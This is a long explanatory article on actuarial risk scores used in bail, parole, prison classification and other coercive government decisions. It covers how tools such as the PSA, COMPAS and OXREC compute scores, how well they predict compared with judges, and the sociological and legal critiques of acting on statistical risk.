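# Actuarial risk scores in coercive government decisions, and how officials defer to them

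## What is an actuarial risk score, and which coercive decisions does it inform?

An actuarial risk score is a number that a fixed rule computes from recorded facts about a person. It ranks that person against others or estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest. Governments use these scores when they decide whom to jail before trial, whom to parole, which families to investigate and which benefit claims to treat as suspect. The word "actuarial" comes from insurance, where a company prices a policy by the past losses of similar customers. A judge similarly learns from a defendant's risk score how often people with similar records missed court or were arrested again.

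An official usually makes the final decision, so a score affects people mostly through how that official uses it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, separates three easily confused questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what judges decide once they have it. These questions need separate answers because a tool can predict well and still change no decisions if judges ignore it.

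### From record to recommendation

Turning a person's file into a recommendation takes four steps. First, someone collects facts such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. Next, a rule converts the facts into a score, usually by adding points. Policymakers or designers then divide the range of scores into risk categories, such as low, moderate and high. Finally, a policy assigns a recommended action, such as release without bail, to each score or category.

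Data can show that 45% of the people with a certain score were arrested again, but not whether 45% is "high" or what a court should do about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of cut-off as a normative matter. A lower cut-off flags more people who would not be arrested again, while a higher one misses more people who would be. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, similarly calls the recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. She objects that people use "the algorithm" to mean both the prediction and the recommendation, so studies of its effects mix up a new forecast with a new policy.

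An official overrides a recommendation by deciding against it. A harsh override is more coercive than the recommendation, such as jailing someone when the policy pointed to release, and a lenient override is less coercive. An official follows a recommendation by deciding in line with it, even if they would have made the same decision without it. An official defers only if the recommendation changed their decision to match it. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence of deference.

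### Scoring one defendant

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good tool to work through by hand because its weights are public. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the PSA, reports in *Implementing the PSA* that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have implemented it statewide, and that many counties and cities also use it. The PSA uses nine factors to produce results on three scales: failure to appear in court, new criminal arrest, and new violent criminal arrest. The points below come from the same organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

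In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he has missed two court hearings in the past two years. He has no convictions for felonies or violent offences and has never been sentenced to incarceration.

| Factor on the new-arrest scale | Points available | This defendant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
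| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 21 | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | No | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | None | 0 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | Two | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | No | 0 |
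| **Total** | **13** | | **8** |

A conversion table then turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. Zero points give a score of 1; 1 or 2 points give 2; 3 or 4 give 3; 5 or 6 give 4; 7 or 8 give 5; and 9 to 13 give 6. The defendant's 8 points give him a score of 5. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 4 for the missed hearings, and these 6 points convert to a 5 on that scale. On the violence scale he has 2 points, fewer than the 4 needed for a flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring real cases by hand, to avoid mistakes.

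The release matrix of Tuolumne County, California (2024), prints a success rate beside each PSA score. Most people with a 5, the second-highest score on either scale, succeeded: 55% of those with a 5 for new arrest stayed free of arrest, and 69% of those with a 5 for failure to appear came to court. These rates come from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, and the county plans to replace them when it has its own figures.

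The PSA itself makes no recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves that to local policymakers, who draw up a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release. In Tuolumne County, a pair of fives leads to Release Level 3, which means court reminders, monthly checks for new charges, monthly check-ins, and no electronic monitoring. Staff may raise the level by one if the offence was serious or violent, whatever the score. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores lead to Risk Level 5, which means a detention hearing, and maximum supervision if the court releases the defendant.

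New Orleans and Tuolumne County treat the same man with the same scores differently because their local policies differ. New Orleans also departs from the guide, which leaves detention out of the matrix on the ground that the law determines who is eligible for it. A small change in the facts can change the recommendation. If the defendant had been 23, he would have had 6 points for new arrest and a score of 4, and New Orleans would have recommended release under intensive supervision. His level in Tuolumne County would have stayed the same.

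### Where the tools came from

Adding up points is an old method. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of some 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. In 1928 he published tables that gave a prisoner one point for each of 21 facts associated with success on parole. A Stanford Law School fact sheet on the Public Safety Assessment (2019) still mentions the "Burgess Method" as one way of setting weights.

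The Level of Service inventories grew out of clinical psychology and criminology. The LSI-R, the revised version from the 1990s, became one of the most widely used instruments in sentencing and probation. Its developers offered it as a systematic alternative to a clinician's judgement. It covers circumstances that can change, such as work and drug use, as well as the criminal record. COMPAS is a similar commercial instrument from Equivant (formerly Northpointe). California's prison staff complete it through a 74-question interview, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026).

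The PSA uses far less information. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, looked for risk factors in 746,525 cases from more than 300 US jurisdictions, and Kentucky began piloting the result in 2013. The weights were originally odds ratios from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an event when the other facts stay the same. The developers then rounded them to make scoring easier. The PSA adds points even though the effects in the regression multiply, so the score only approximates the model. Finding the success rate for each score therefore requires counting what happened to people who received it.

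Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools now in use are still simple weighted sums of this sort, though people often call them artificial intelligence. They could identify only one deployed criminal justice tool that uses advanced machine learning, in which a program finds the form of the rule in the data. That tool, used by the Pennsylvania parole board, is a "random forest" that pools the results of many decision trees. Albright describes COMPAS as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to attempts to reconstruct it, which suggest something close to a weighted sum. Equivant, its developer, publishes little, so outsiders cannot be certain, but these reconstructions are better evidence than the tool's reputation. Machine learning may add little anyway, because the inputs are few and simple (age, record, pending charges), and studies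 comparing it with older methods on such data have mixed results.

### How much the official still decides

Albright sorts the possible arrangements by how heavily they rely on the algorithm. At one extreme, the official has no score. In between, the official may see a prediction of risk without advice, as Kentucky's bail judges did before June 2011, or a prediction with a recommendation of the decision the policy favours. Kentucky adopted the latter when it began to recommend that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Lenient decisions became more common, even though the state computed risk exactly as before. At the other extreme, a binding rule converts the score into the outcome, as in Louisiana, where a score can rule out parole.

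### The decisions

Bail is the most studied of these decisions. After an arrest, a judge has a few minutes to set the terms of the defendant's release, which in the United States often include money. By law, the judge should choose the least restrictive terms that will secure the defendant's return to court and keep the public safe. A forecast suits this task unusually well because the judge has to predict what the defendant will do. The decision matters a great deal, since time in jail before trial affects a defendant's chance of conviction.

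A forecast is less suited to sentencing, because the judge also weighs retribution and deterrence, and the chance of a new offence bears on only part of the sentence. Albright sees sentencing guidelines as closely related to today's recommendations, because legislatures wrote them to structure judges' discretion.

Parole boards ask whether a prisoner would reoffend if released early. Prison staff predict violence or misconduct when a prisoner arrives and at intervals afterwards, and use the prediction to assign a security level. That level determines how freely he moves, how closely staff watch him and often which courses he can take. This use of scores is less visible than parole, and it affects prisoners who are years away from a parole hearing.

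In child protection, the score usually comes at the start, when a hotline worker hears an allegation of neglect or abuse and has to decide whether to send an investigator to the home. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the best-known example, software uses county records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20, which the worker sees. The coercion begins with a visit the family did not ask for and can end with the removal of a child.

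Benefit agencies use scores to flag claims that may be fraudulent or mistaken. An investigator may then demand documents, or the agency may withhold payment. California's Employment Development Department, for example, runs a Thomson Reuters fraud detection system on unemployment insurance claims, and the state acknowledges that the system materially affects claimants' access to benefits. These scores mostly estimate a present fact, whether a claim is false, and predict a future event only in a loose sense.

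Immigration officers decide whether to detain people while their cases are pending. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has given its officers a computed risk classification and, for a time, recommendations to release. Albright discusses work by Hausman (2024) which found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed those recommendations. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole drop.

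### Current use

Every US state uses some algorithm in criminal justice, according to a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center that Albright cites. The Justice Department's inventory of artificial intelligence grew to 315 entries in 2025, 114 of them "high-impact", according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. One of them, BRAVO, predicts misconduct by newly admitted federal prisoners, and the Bureau of Prisons uses its predictions to assign security levels. Another, PATTERN, predicts reoffending. The inventory classifies PATTERN as "agentic" AI, a term for software that carries out tasks with some independence, and dates its use from July 2025. Both details are hard to reconcile with the tool's history, since the department introduced PATTERN in 2019 as an ordinary points scale, so the label is a poor guide to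 how PATTERN computes its scores.

California has disclosed more. A 2023 law requires its technology department to list every "high-risk" system that assists or replaces officials' discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The list published on June 12, 2026 has six systems in use, including some that the state had failed to report a year earlier (KPBS, *California admits using high-risk AI*, 2026). The list may still be incomplete because each agency judges for itself whether a system qualifies, and six agencies reported systems and then withdrew them.

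Three of the six belong to the prison system. The California Static Risk Assessment uses age, gender, convictions, and violations of earlier sentences or supervision to estimate the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that risk instruments do not use gender as a predictor, but this one does.) It sorts people into levels from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk of violence).

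California uses this score in several of Albright's arrangements at once. Staff use it to set priorities for education and job training. Software for parole violations combines the score with the gravity of the violation to give the parole agent a "response level" with sanctions attached. For the state's community reentry programs, the score is binding, and a person at level 5 cannot take part. The prison department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. California also uses COMPAS to choose rehabilitation programs, but a counsellor can override that result if they think a very old crime has inflated it.

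Poland's prison service has spent more than a year introducing PSORR, whose Polish name means roughly "in-depth system for assessing the risk of reoffending". The system is meant to standardise a forecast that used to depend on how much experience and time a single prison counsellor had. Now a counsellor, a psychologist and a security officer each answer its questions separately, and the program returns a figure between 20% and 100%, the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reports. The forecast informs decisions on classification, unescorted work outside the prison, temporary leave, electronic monitoring and early release.

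Courts need not follow the score. Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the penitentiary division of a court in Opole, treats it as a hint and often finds the written part of the report more useful, since it shows what staff entered. He has seen negative forecasts for prisoners who had their governor's support. Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects to the scale's 20% minimum because she says some of her clients pose no risk at all. The penal scholar Paweł Kobes answers that nobody can say so of a person who has been in prison. Neither can check how the scale works. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice ministry for the source code, the weights and the error rates in December 2025, received none of them, and has since gone to court over the ministry's failure to respond.

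The newest of these tools, in Michigan, was still a plan in early November 2026. On October 29, the state's corrections department announced that it would pilot a new classification system in selected men's prisons from December 1 and then decide whether to use it more widely (Mathews, 2026, *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*). The nonprofit technology organisation Recidiviz helped develop the system. Michigan has four general security levels for about 32,000 prisoners, and the new system would let staff review a prisoner's level using current data instead of at fixed intervals. The department expects it to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement does not explain how that figure was calculated. It could refer to very different measures, such as AUC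 (the chance that a randomly chosen prisoner who turns violent has a higher score than one who does not) or the number of assaults that the old system missed.

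## How well do risk scores predict, and do they beat human judgement?

Researchers mostly judge risk scores by AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people by risk. They sometimes also report calibration, which measures how closely the predicted percentages match how often the outcome occurs. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a court releases five defendants, and a tool puts their risks of arrest at 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Police later arrest the first and the third. Pairing each arrested defendant with each one who was not arrested makes six pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the arrested defendant had the higher score. The defendant at 50% scored higher than all three who were not arrested, and the defendant at 30% scored higher than all but the one at 40%. The tool ranked five of the six pairs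 correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Checking calibration requires larger groups. If a tool gives 1,000 people a 30% risk and is well calibrated, police will later arrest about 300 of them. If they arrest only 150, the tool's estimate was twice the true risk. Halving every percentage would correct this without changing the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same. A judge therefore cannot use the AUC to check whether a 30% score means a 30% chance of arrest.

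Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right, is a more familiar measure but easy to misread. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

### What the validation studies found

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. Smaller studies and studies by developers tended to report better results.

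The two teams describe overlapping numbers very differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the validity of pretrial tools typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools "poor to moderate". Published scales for labelling AUCs differ, so the numbers are a better guide than the labels.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of those 16 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of how the data were analysed. Of the 11 sentencing tools they searched for, two had no eligible validation study, and two more had been validated only by their developers. The LSI-R had the most evidence, with six large independent studies and AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69.

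The biggest gap in the evidence is on calibration, which is how closely predicted reoffending rates match actual ones. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review reported it, and both tested the Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. In one study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out good calibration.

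### What a score means for one person

An AUC of 0.70 means that a tool gives the higher score to the person who was later arrested in seven out of ten pairs of one person who was arrested and one who was not. It does not mean that a high-scoring defendant has a 70% chance of arrest, or that the tool is right about 70% of defendants. For judging one defendant, a more useful figure is how often police arrested other people with the same score, which depends heavily on the base rate.

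*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that police typically arrest less than 1% to 3% of released defendants for a violent offence before trial. Critics argue that nobody can reliably predict something so rare. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend risk assessment tools, reply that the tools predict it much better than chance.

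An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. Of 1,000 released defendants, police will arrest 20 for violence. A tool flags half of those 20 and a fifth of the other 980, which is about what an AUC of 0.7 allows. It therefore flags 206 people, of whom 10 (about 5%) are later arrested for violence. Among the 794 people it does not flag, the rate is about 1.3%. Flagged people are thus nearly four times as likely as the rest to be arrested for violence, but a court that jailed all of them would jail about 20 people for each violent arrest it prevented.

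Even these rates describe arrests rather than offences. Many crimes never reach the police, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. The number of arrests in an area also depends on how many officers work there. When developers build a tool on arrest records and researchers test it on the same kind of records, heavy policing of a neighbourhood can raise its residents' scores and then make those scores look accurate. This is one cause of the dispute over error rates by race.

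Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that official records contain bias, and they recommend testing the tools against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports as well. They also note that a judge who reads the same record without a tool takes in the same bias, which is true but does not make the tool's predictions more accurate.

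### OXREC in the Netherlands

A published AUC describes a tool as researchers tested it, which may differ from the tool officials use. Dutch probation officers use OXREC when they advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. Researchers at Oxford built OXREC from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, using 15 facts such as age, employment and drug use. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in a test on 15,401 Dutch people, and it greatly overestimated the Dutch risks. The developers then scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor, which corrected the average but did not change the ranking or the Swedish weights that produced it.

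The Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that OXREC had never produced the intended prediction since the probation services introduced it in 2018. Their software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, so it set prisoners' risks too low and other people's too high. It also used the wrong weight for drug problems. The services had no data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as free of it and underestimated the risk of people who had it. To avoid discrimination, the services had also stopped asking about migration background. Instead, everyone received 30.75% of the weight for it, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background.

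The inspectors ran the correct and the faulty calculation on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. For reoffending of any kind, the faulty version gave the wrong risk category in 21% of combinations, and the category was too low in about two-thirds of these. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in 6%. The simulation counted rare and common combinations equally, so 21% is not the share of real people whom the software misclassified. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reports errors in about a quarter of recommendations, but the simulation cannot establish that.

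Officers used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases. The inspectorate could not tell how often officers would have judged differently without it. Officers had been told in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The swapped formulas went unnoticed for about seven years. The probation services have since paused OXREC while they correct it.

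### Tools against people

In the best-known experiment on the question, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from a COMPAS dataset. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

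Dressel and Farid's participants had an advantage over judges because they learned after each answer whether they had been right. A bail judge may wait months to learn how a release turned out, or may never find out. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results under the original conditions. When they withheld feedback, the algorithms outperformed people by a wider margin. The algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant.

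Keily, in *Algorithms getting better at predicting parole outcomes*, reports that with extra information, algorithms were 90% accurate and people were 60% accurate. Keily does not say how many of those being assessed reoffended. If one in ten did, a rule that always predicted "no" would also be 90% accurate. The finding that algorithms did better is more trustworthy than the size of the gap, and it agrees with decades of research, cited by Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, in which statistical predictions beat unaided human ones.

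Participants in these experiments see a short, clean list of relevant facts, while a judge also has police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in court. Some of that extra material may improve a prediction and some of it is noise, so researchers have to study real decisions to find out whether it helps or hurts overall.

### Why real decisions are hard to grade

A court can find out whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing him. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose two defendants have the same score, and the judge jails the one who made threats in the courtroom and releases the other. A researcher who assumes that both would have behaved the same way may underestimate the jailed defendant's risk, because no database recorded the threats. Validation studies have the same problem when they test a tool only on people whom judges released.

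Judges also have aims other than prediction, such as retribution, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender does not prove that the judge misjudged the risk. Researchers who count every such sentence as a prediction error will underestimate how well judges predict.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) designed their study of bail around both problems, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. They chose bail because the law required the judges in their data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which left less room for other aims. They trained an algorithm on recorded facts about defendants, using a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

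To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges had similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. They can count this because all 90 were released. If fewer missed court than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom to jail.

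Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore filled in their outcomes under a range of assumptions about how much information the judges had that was missing from the data.

In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime than before. A court could not have both gains in full. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. Both figures assume that judges would do exactly what the algorithm advised.

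The study also shows that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the next-riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It applied the judges' habits more consistently, which suggests that much of their error was noise.

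Because the judges may have valued something the researchers had missed, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so the other 80% do not necessarily predict well. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges make systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to judges. Whether the algorithm should decide every case depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges do better than the algorithm.

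Kleinberg and Rambachan tested models built for research, but courts mostly use simple points scales. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them, in cases where the options were release on a signature, a small cash bail or a large one. The recommendations did worse. They had a higher false positive rate for reoffending, which suggests that following them would impose cash bail on more people than necessary. The fault may lie in the local policy that turned the scores into recommendations rather than in the scores themselves.

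## What is wrong, according to its critics, with coercing people by statistical risk?

Most of the older objections to risk scores concern the effects on people, crime and justice when the state acts on the scores. Critics in law and sociology often grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the statistics are sound, so better predictions would not answer these objections.

### From judging individuals to managing groups

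The sociological objection starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault's account of nineteenth-century prisons, schools and factories, where staff tried to change people by watching each one closely, comparing him with a norm and training him towards it. An insurance company works out how a behaviour varies across a population and sets its prices accordingly, without needing to change anyone. In *The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* (1988), Simon argues that states and large organisations increasingly behave like the insurer, because changing people is expensive and managing them as they are provokes less resistance.

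He explains the weaker resistance in terms of identity. The older institutions also sorted people, into delinquents, the mentally ill and homosexuals. These labels were degrading, but the people who bore them came to see themselves as a group and could eventually organise as one. Gay liberation, for example, adopted the idea of the homosexual as a type of person, which doctors and legislators had used to control homosexuals.

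Simon thinks a statistical class offers its members nothing comparable. He contrasts the "habitual offender" of the 1920s, whom criminologists pictured as a drug addict, a gambler or a tramp, with the "high-rate offender" of the 1980s, whom researchers identified by variables such as an arrest before age sixteen. People who match on such variables have no shared traditions and may never learn that they are in the same class. Simon calls them an aggregate and concludes that when the state treats people as aggregates, they lose the shared identity that protest depends on.

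Simon and Malcolm Feeley, another legal scholar, applied the idea to criminal justice in *The New Penology* (1992) and in a further article in 1994. They described changes in its language, from the moral description of an offender to the probabilities of a population; in its aims, from punishing or reforming offenders to managing dangerous groups efficiently; and in its techniques. They called this actuarial justice, meaning the management of people by the statistical risk of their group rather than by judgement of what they did or who they are. About a decade later, Feeley wrote in *Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial* that the analysis of risk had become commonplace among scholars of criminal law.

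*The new penology* (Slingeneyer, 2007) describes Feeley and Simon's concept as an analytical grid, a set of categories for understanding changes in punishment. This modest claim is hard to refute, because a grid can be useful even if many courts do not fit it.

Many judges in Virginia were not sentencing people by risk category, even though it was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. The state uses a short worksheet to identify non-violent offenders who could be spared prison. Garrett and Monahan (2018), in *Judging Risk*, found that 3,396 of the 8,443 people who qualified for assessment scored as low risk. Judges gave only 42.2% of those low-risk people an alternative sentence, usually time in a local jail instead of a state prison. When Garrett and Monahan surveyed the state's judges, some welcomed the scores, but one reported paying them very little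 attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." We cannot tell from the 42.2% what the same judges would have done without the worksheet.

Prisons and probation services fit Simon's account better. California's reentry programs exclude everyone in the highest risk category, and Dutch probation officers' judgements usually matched OXREC's result. But correctional officials still try to change people. California, for example, uses COMPAS to choose rehabilitation programs. Simon noted in 1988 that the penal system kept unusually closely to the old disciplinary approach. He also thought that actuarial methods might reduce imprisonment if they succeeded, though he admitted that sentences were then getting longer. US prison populations kept growing every year until 2007.

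There is less evidence for the claim about protest. Simon concedes that he cannot imagine a statistical test that would prove it, and the cases he mentions can be read either way. People fought insurers who refused to cover poor or black neighbourhoods, and women successfully sued a public utility that charged them more for their pensions. Both groups resisted a statistical classification, but their members already shared a neighbourhood, race or sex, so Simon can answer that these older identities made the resistance possible. To test his claim, a researcher would need to compare how people organise under the two kinds of classification, which is difficult when most prisoners have both a criminal label and a risk score.

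It is also doubtful that risk scores have left behind the idea of a criminal type. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the crime prediction algorithms of the 1920s to the 1950s to a school of thought that attributed crime to the inherent defects of certain classes of people. Simon partly allows for this. He reads Burgess's parole tables as comparisons between types, such as alcoholics and gamblers, but argues that later researchers dropped the types and kept only the variables. Officials who use the scores may still think in types, and a parole agent who reads "high risk of violence" on a file may well picture a certain kind of man.

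### Targeting and the total amount of crime

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, makes a practical objection in *Against Prediction* (2007), which is mainly about policing. He argues that acting on accurate predictions can increase crime. Police have a limited number of officers, so if they watch a high-risk group more closely, they must watch everyone else less. The people watched less are then less likely to be caught, so they may offend more. Economists had defended profiling by arguing that it raises the share of searches that uncover a crime. In *Harcourt contra divinationem* (2007), his review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that this is the wrong measure, because the purpose of a police force is to reduce crime.

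In a hypothetical illustration of the argument, the police at first pay equal attention to everyone in a population of 1,000. They then shift some of that attention to the 200 people in the high-risk group.

| | High-risk group (200 people) | Everyone else (800 people) | Total offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 10% offend: 20 offences | 5% offend: 40 offences | 60 |
| After the shift | 9% offend: 18 offences | 5.5% offend: 44 offences | 62 |

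Targeting the high-risk group leads it to commit two fewer offences and everyone else to commit four more, so the total rises by two. The predictions were still right, since the high-risk group offends more often than everyone else both before and after the targeting.

The effect on crime depends on how strongly each group's offending responds to policing. Suppose the police originally searched one person in ten in each group, making 20 searches in the high-risk group and 80 among everyone else, and then moved 20 searches to the high-risk group. Suppose also that offending fell by a tenth in the high-risk group, where searches doubled, and rose by a tenth among everyone else, where searches fell by a quarter. Economists measure such responses by elasticity, the percentage change in offending divided by the percentage change in policing. Ignoring the minus sign, the elasticity is 0.1 for the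 high-risk group and 0.4 for everyone else.

If the high-risk group also had an elasticity of 0.4, its offending rate would fall to 6%. It would commit 12 offences and everyone else would still commit 44, so the total would drop to 56. At an elasticity of 0.2, the total would stay at 60. Harcourt's result therefore depends on the assumption that the targeted group responds much less to enforcement than other people do. For a small shift away from equal searching, total crime rises only if the high-risk group's elasticity multiplied by its offending rate is lower than the same product for everyone else. In this example the high-risk group offends twice as often, so its elasticity would have to be less than half that of everyone else.

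The other group's larger size does not produce the result by itself, although Shalizi partly attributes the result to it. Moving 20 searches changes the chance of being searched four times as much in a group of 200 as in a group of 800, which cancels out the difference in size.

A high-risk group might plausibly respond less to policing, for example because its members may have few legal ways to earn a living. But Shalizi writes that nobody knows how much crime responds to policing, and he concludes that in every controversial case there is no reason to think profiling helps. By the same reasoning, there is no reason to think it does harm. The sociologist Peter Moskos, who also reviewed the book, calls the argument more theory than practice. Police records cannot easily settle the matter because, as Harcourt explains, a group's offending rate may itself depend on how heavily the police target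 it. Harcourt considers the rate under random searches the only proper basis for comparing groups.

Yoram Margalioth, in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (online 2018), replies that profiling is always efficient if the police implement it properly. He and Harcourt can both be right if "properly" means searching wherever one more search prevents the most crime. In the example above, the police would then have to search the low-risk group more. They could not learn this from a risk score, because it estimates how likely people are to offend, not how much they would respond to being watched.

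The argument also applies better to some coercive decisions than to others. Detention can reduce crime without deterring anyone, because a jailed defendant cannot commit burglaries outside. Checks for benefit fraud are closer to policing. If an agency can investigate only a limited number of claims and concentrates on one type of claimant, others can cheat more easily. Harcourt's answer to his critics, *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (online 2018), lists a similar use, the US tax authority's algorithms for detecting evaders, among the methods that trouble him.

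### The claim to be treated as an individual

Many people feel it is wrong to jail a man because of what other people did. Critics argue that the state may take away a person's liberty only for reasons that concern that person, and that a risk score cannot justify detaining him because it reflects what happened to others with similar records. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, said in 2014 that using group data to make a decision about an individual could lead to "fundamental unfairness", as Garrett and Monahan record.

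The US Supreme Court accepted this objection in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a pension case that Simon discusses. The utility required female employees to pay more into its retirement plan because women live longer on average. The Court agreed that the average was accurate, but no individual woman could count on living long enough to get her extra contributions back. It struck the rule down because it read the law against sex discrimination in employment as protecting individuals rather than groups. Defenders of the ruling, whom Simon quotes, pointed out that the utility's reasoning could also justify a parole board in releasing a white prisoner and holding a black one with the same record, if race correlated with reoffending.

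An accurate generalisation about a group can still be an unacceptable reason for treating one of its members worse. But officials cannot predict what someone will do without generalising from other people. A judge who jails a man because he has missed two hearings relies on a belief about people who miss hearings, and a psychologist who considers him dangerous because he is impulsive relies on a belief about impulsive people. If inferences from groups are unfair as such, then so is clinical judgement, and so is every other way of detaining people for what they might do. John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, two psychologists who defend the use of risk assessment in sentencing, therefore treat a ban on such inferences as one of the main problems in the debate (*Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing*, 2016).

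Some critics accept this and oppose prediction altogether. Harcourt wants officials to predict less, though as Shalizi notes, he does not want to return to the intuitions of police officers and jailers, because the public can examine a formula but not a hunch. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), he argues for ending mass incarceration by sending fewer people to prison, not by shortening the terms of those whom an instrument rates as safe. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, consider it presumptively illegitimate to base decisions about people on machine learning predictions of what they will do, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use such a system. Neither position helps a bail judge much when the law requires the judge to assess flight risk, because a judge who refuses to look at a score must still make the prediction unaided.

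Even if all prediction generalises, the individual can still demand a chance to show that he is unlike the others in his class. The shoplifting defendant scored earlier would have got the same points for his two missed hearings if he had spent both days in hospital. A judge can consider that explanation, but the PSA has no input for it. *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021), a defence of risk-based decisions, treats this as a complaint about procedure, under the heading of "voice".

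A critic can also object to particular facts used in a score. Simon observes that people want to be judged by what reflects their own efforts rather than by what they cannot help. A defendant is usually responsible for missing a hearing but cannot help being 21. A critic can therefore accept a score built from past conduct and reject one that adds points for age, sex or unemployment.

### Risk and desert

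If the shoplifting defendant had been two years older, New Orleans would have recommended his release instead of a detention hearing, even though he would have done the same things.

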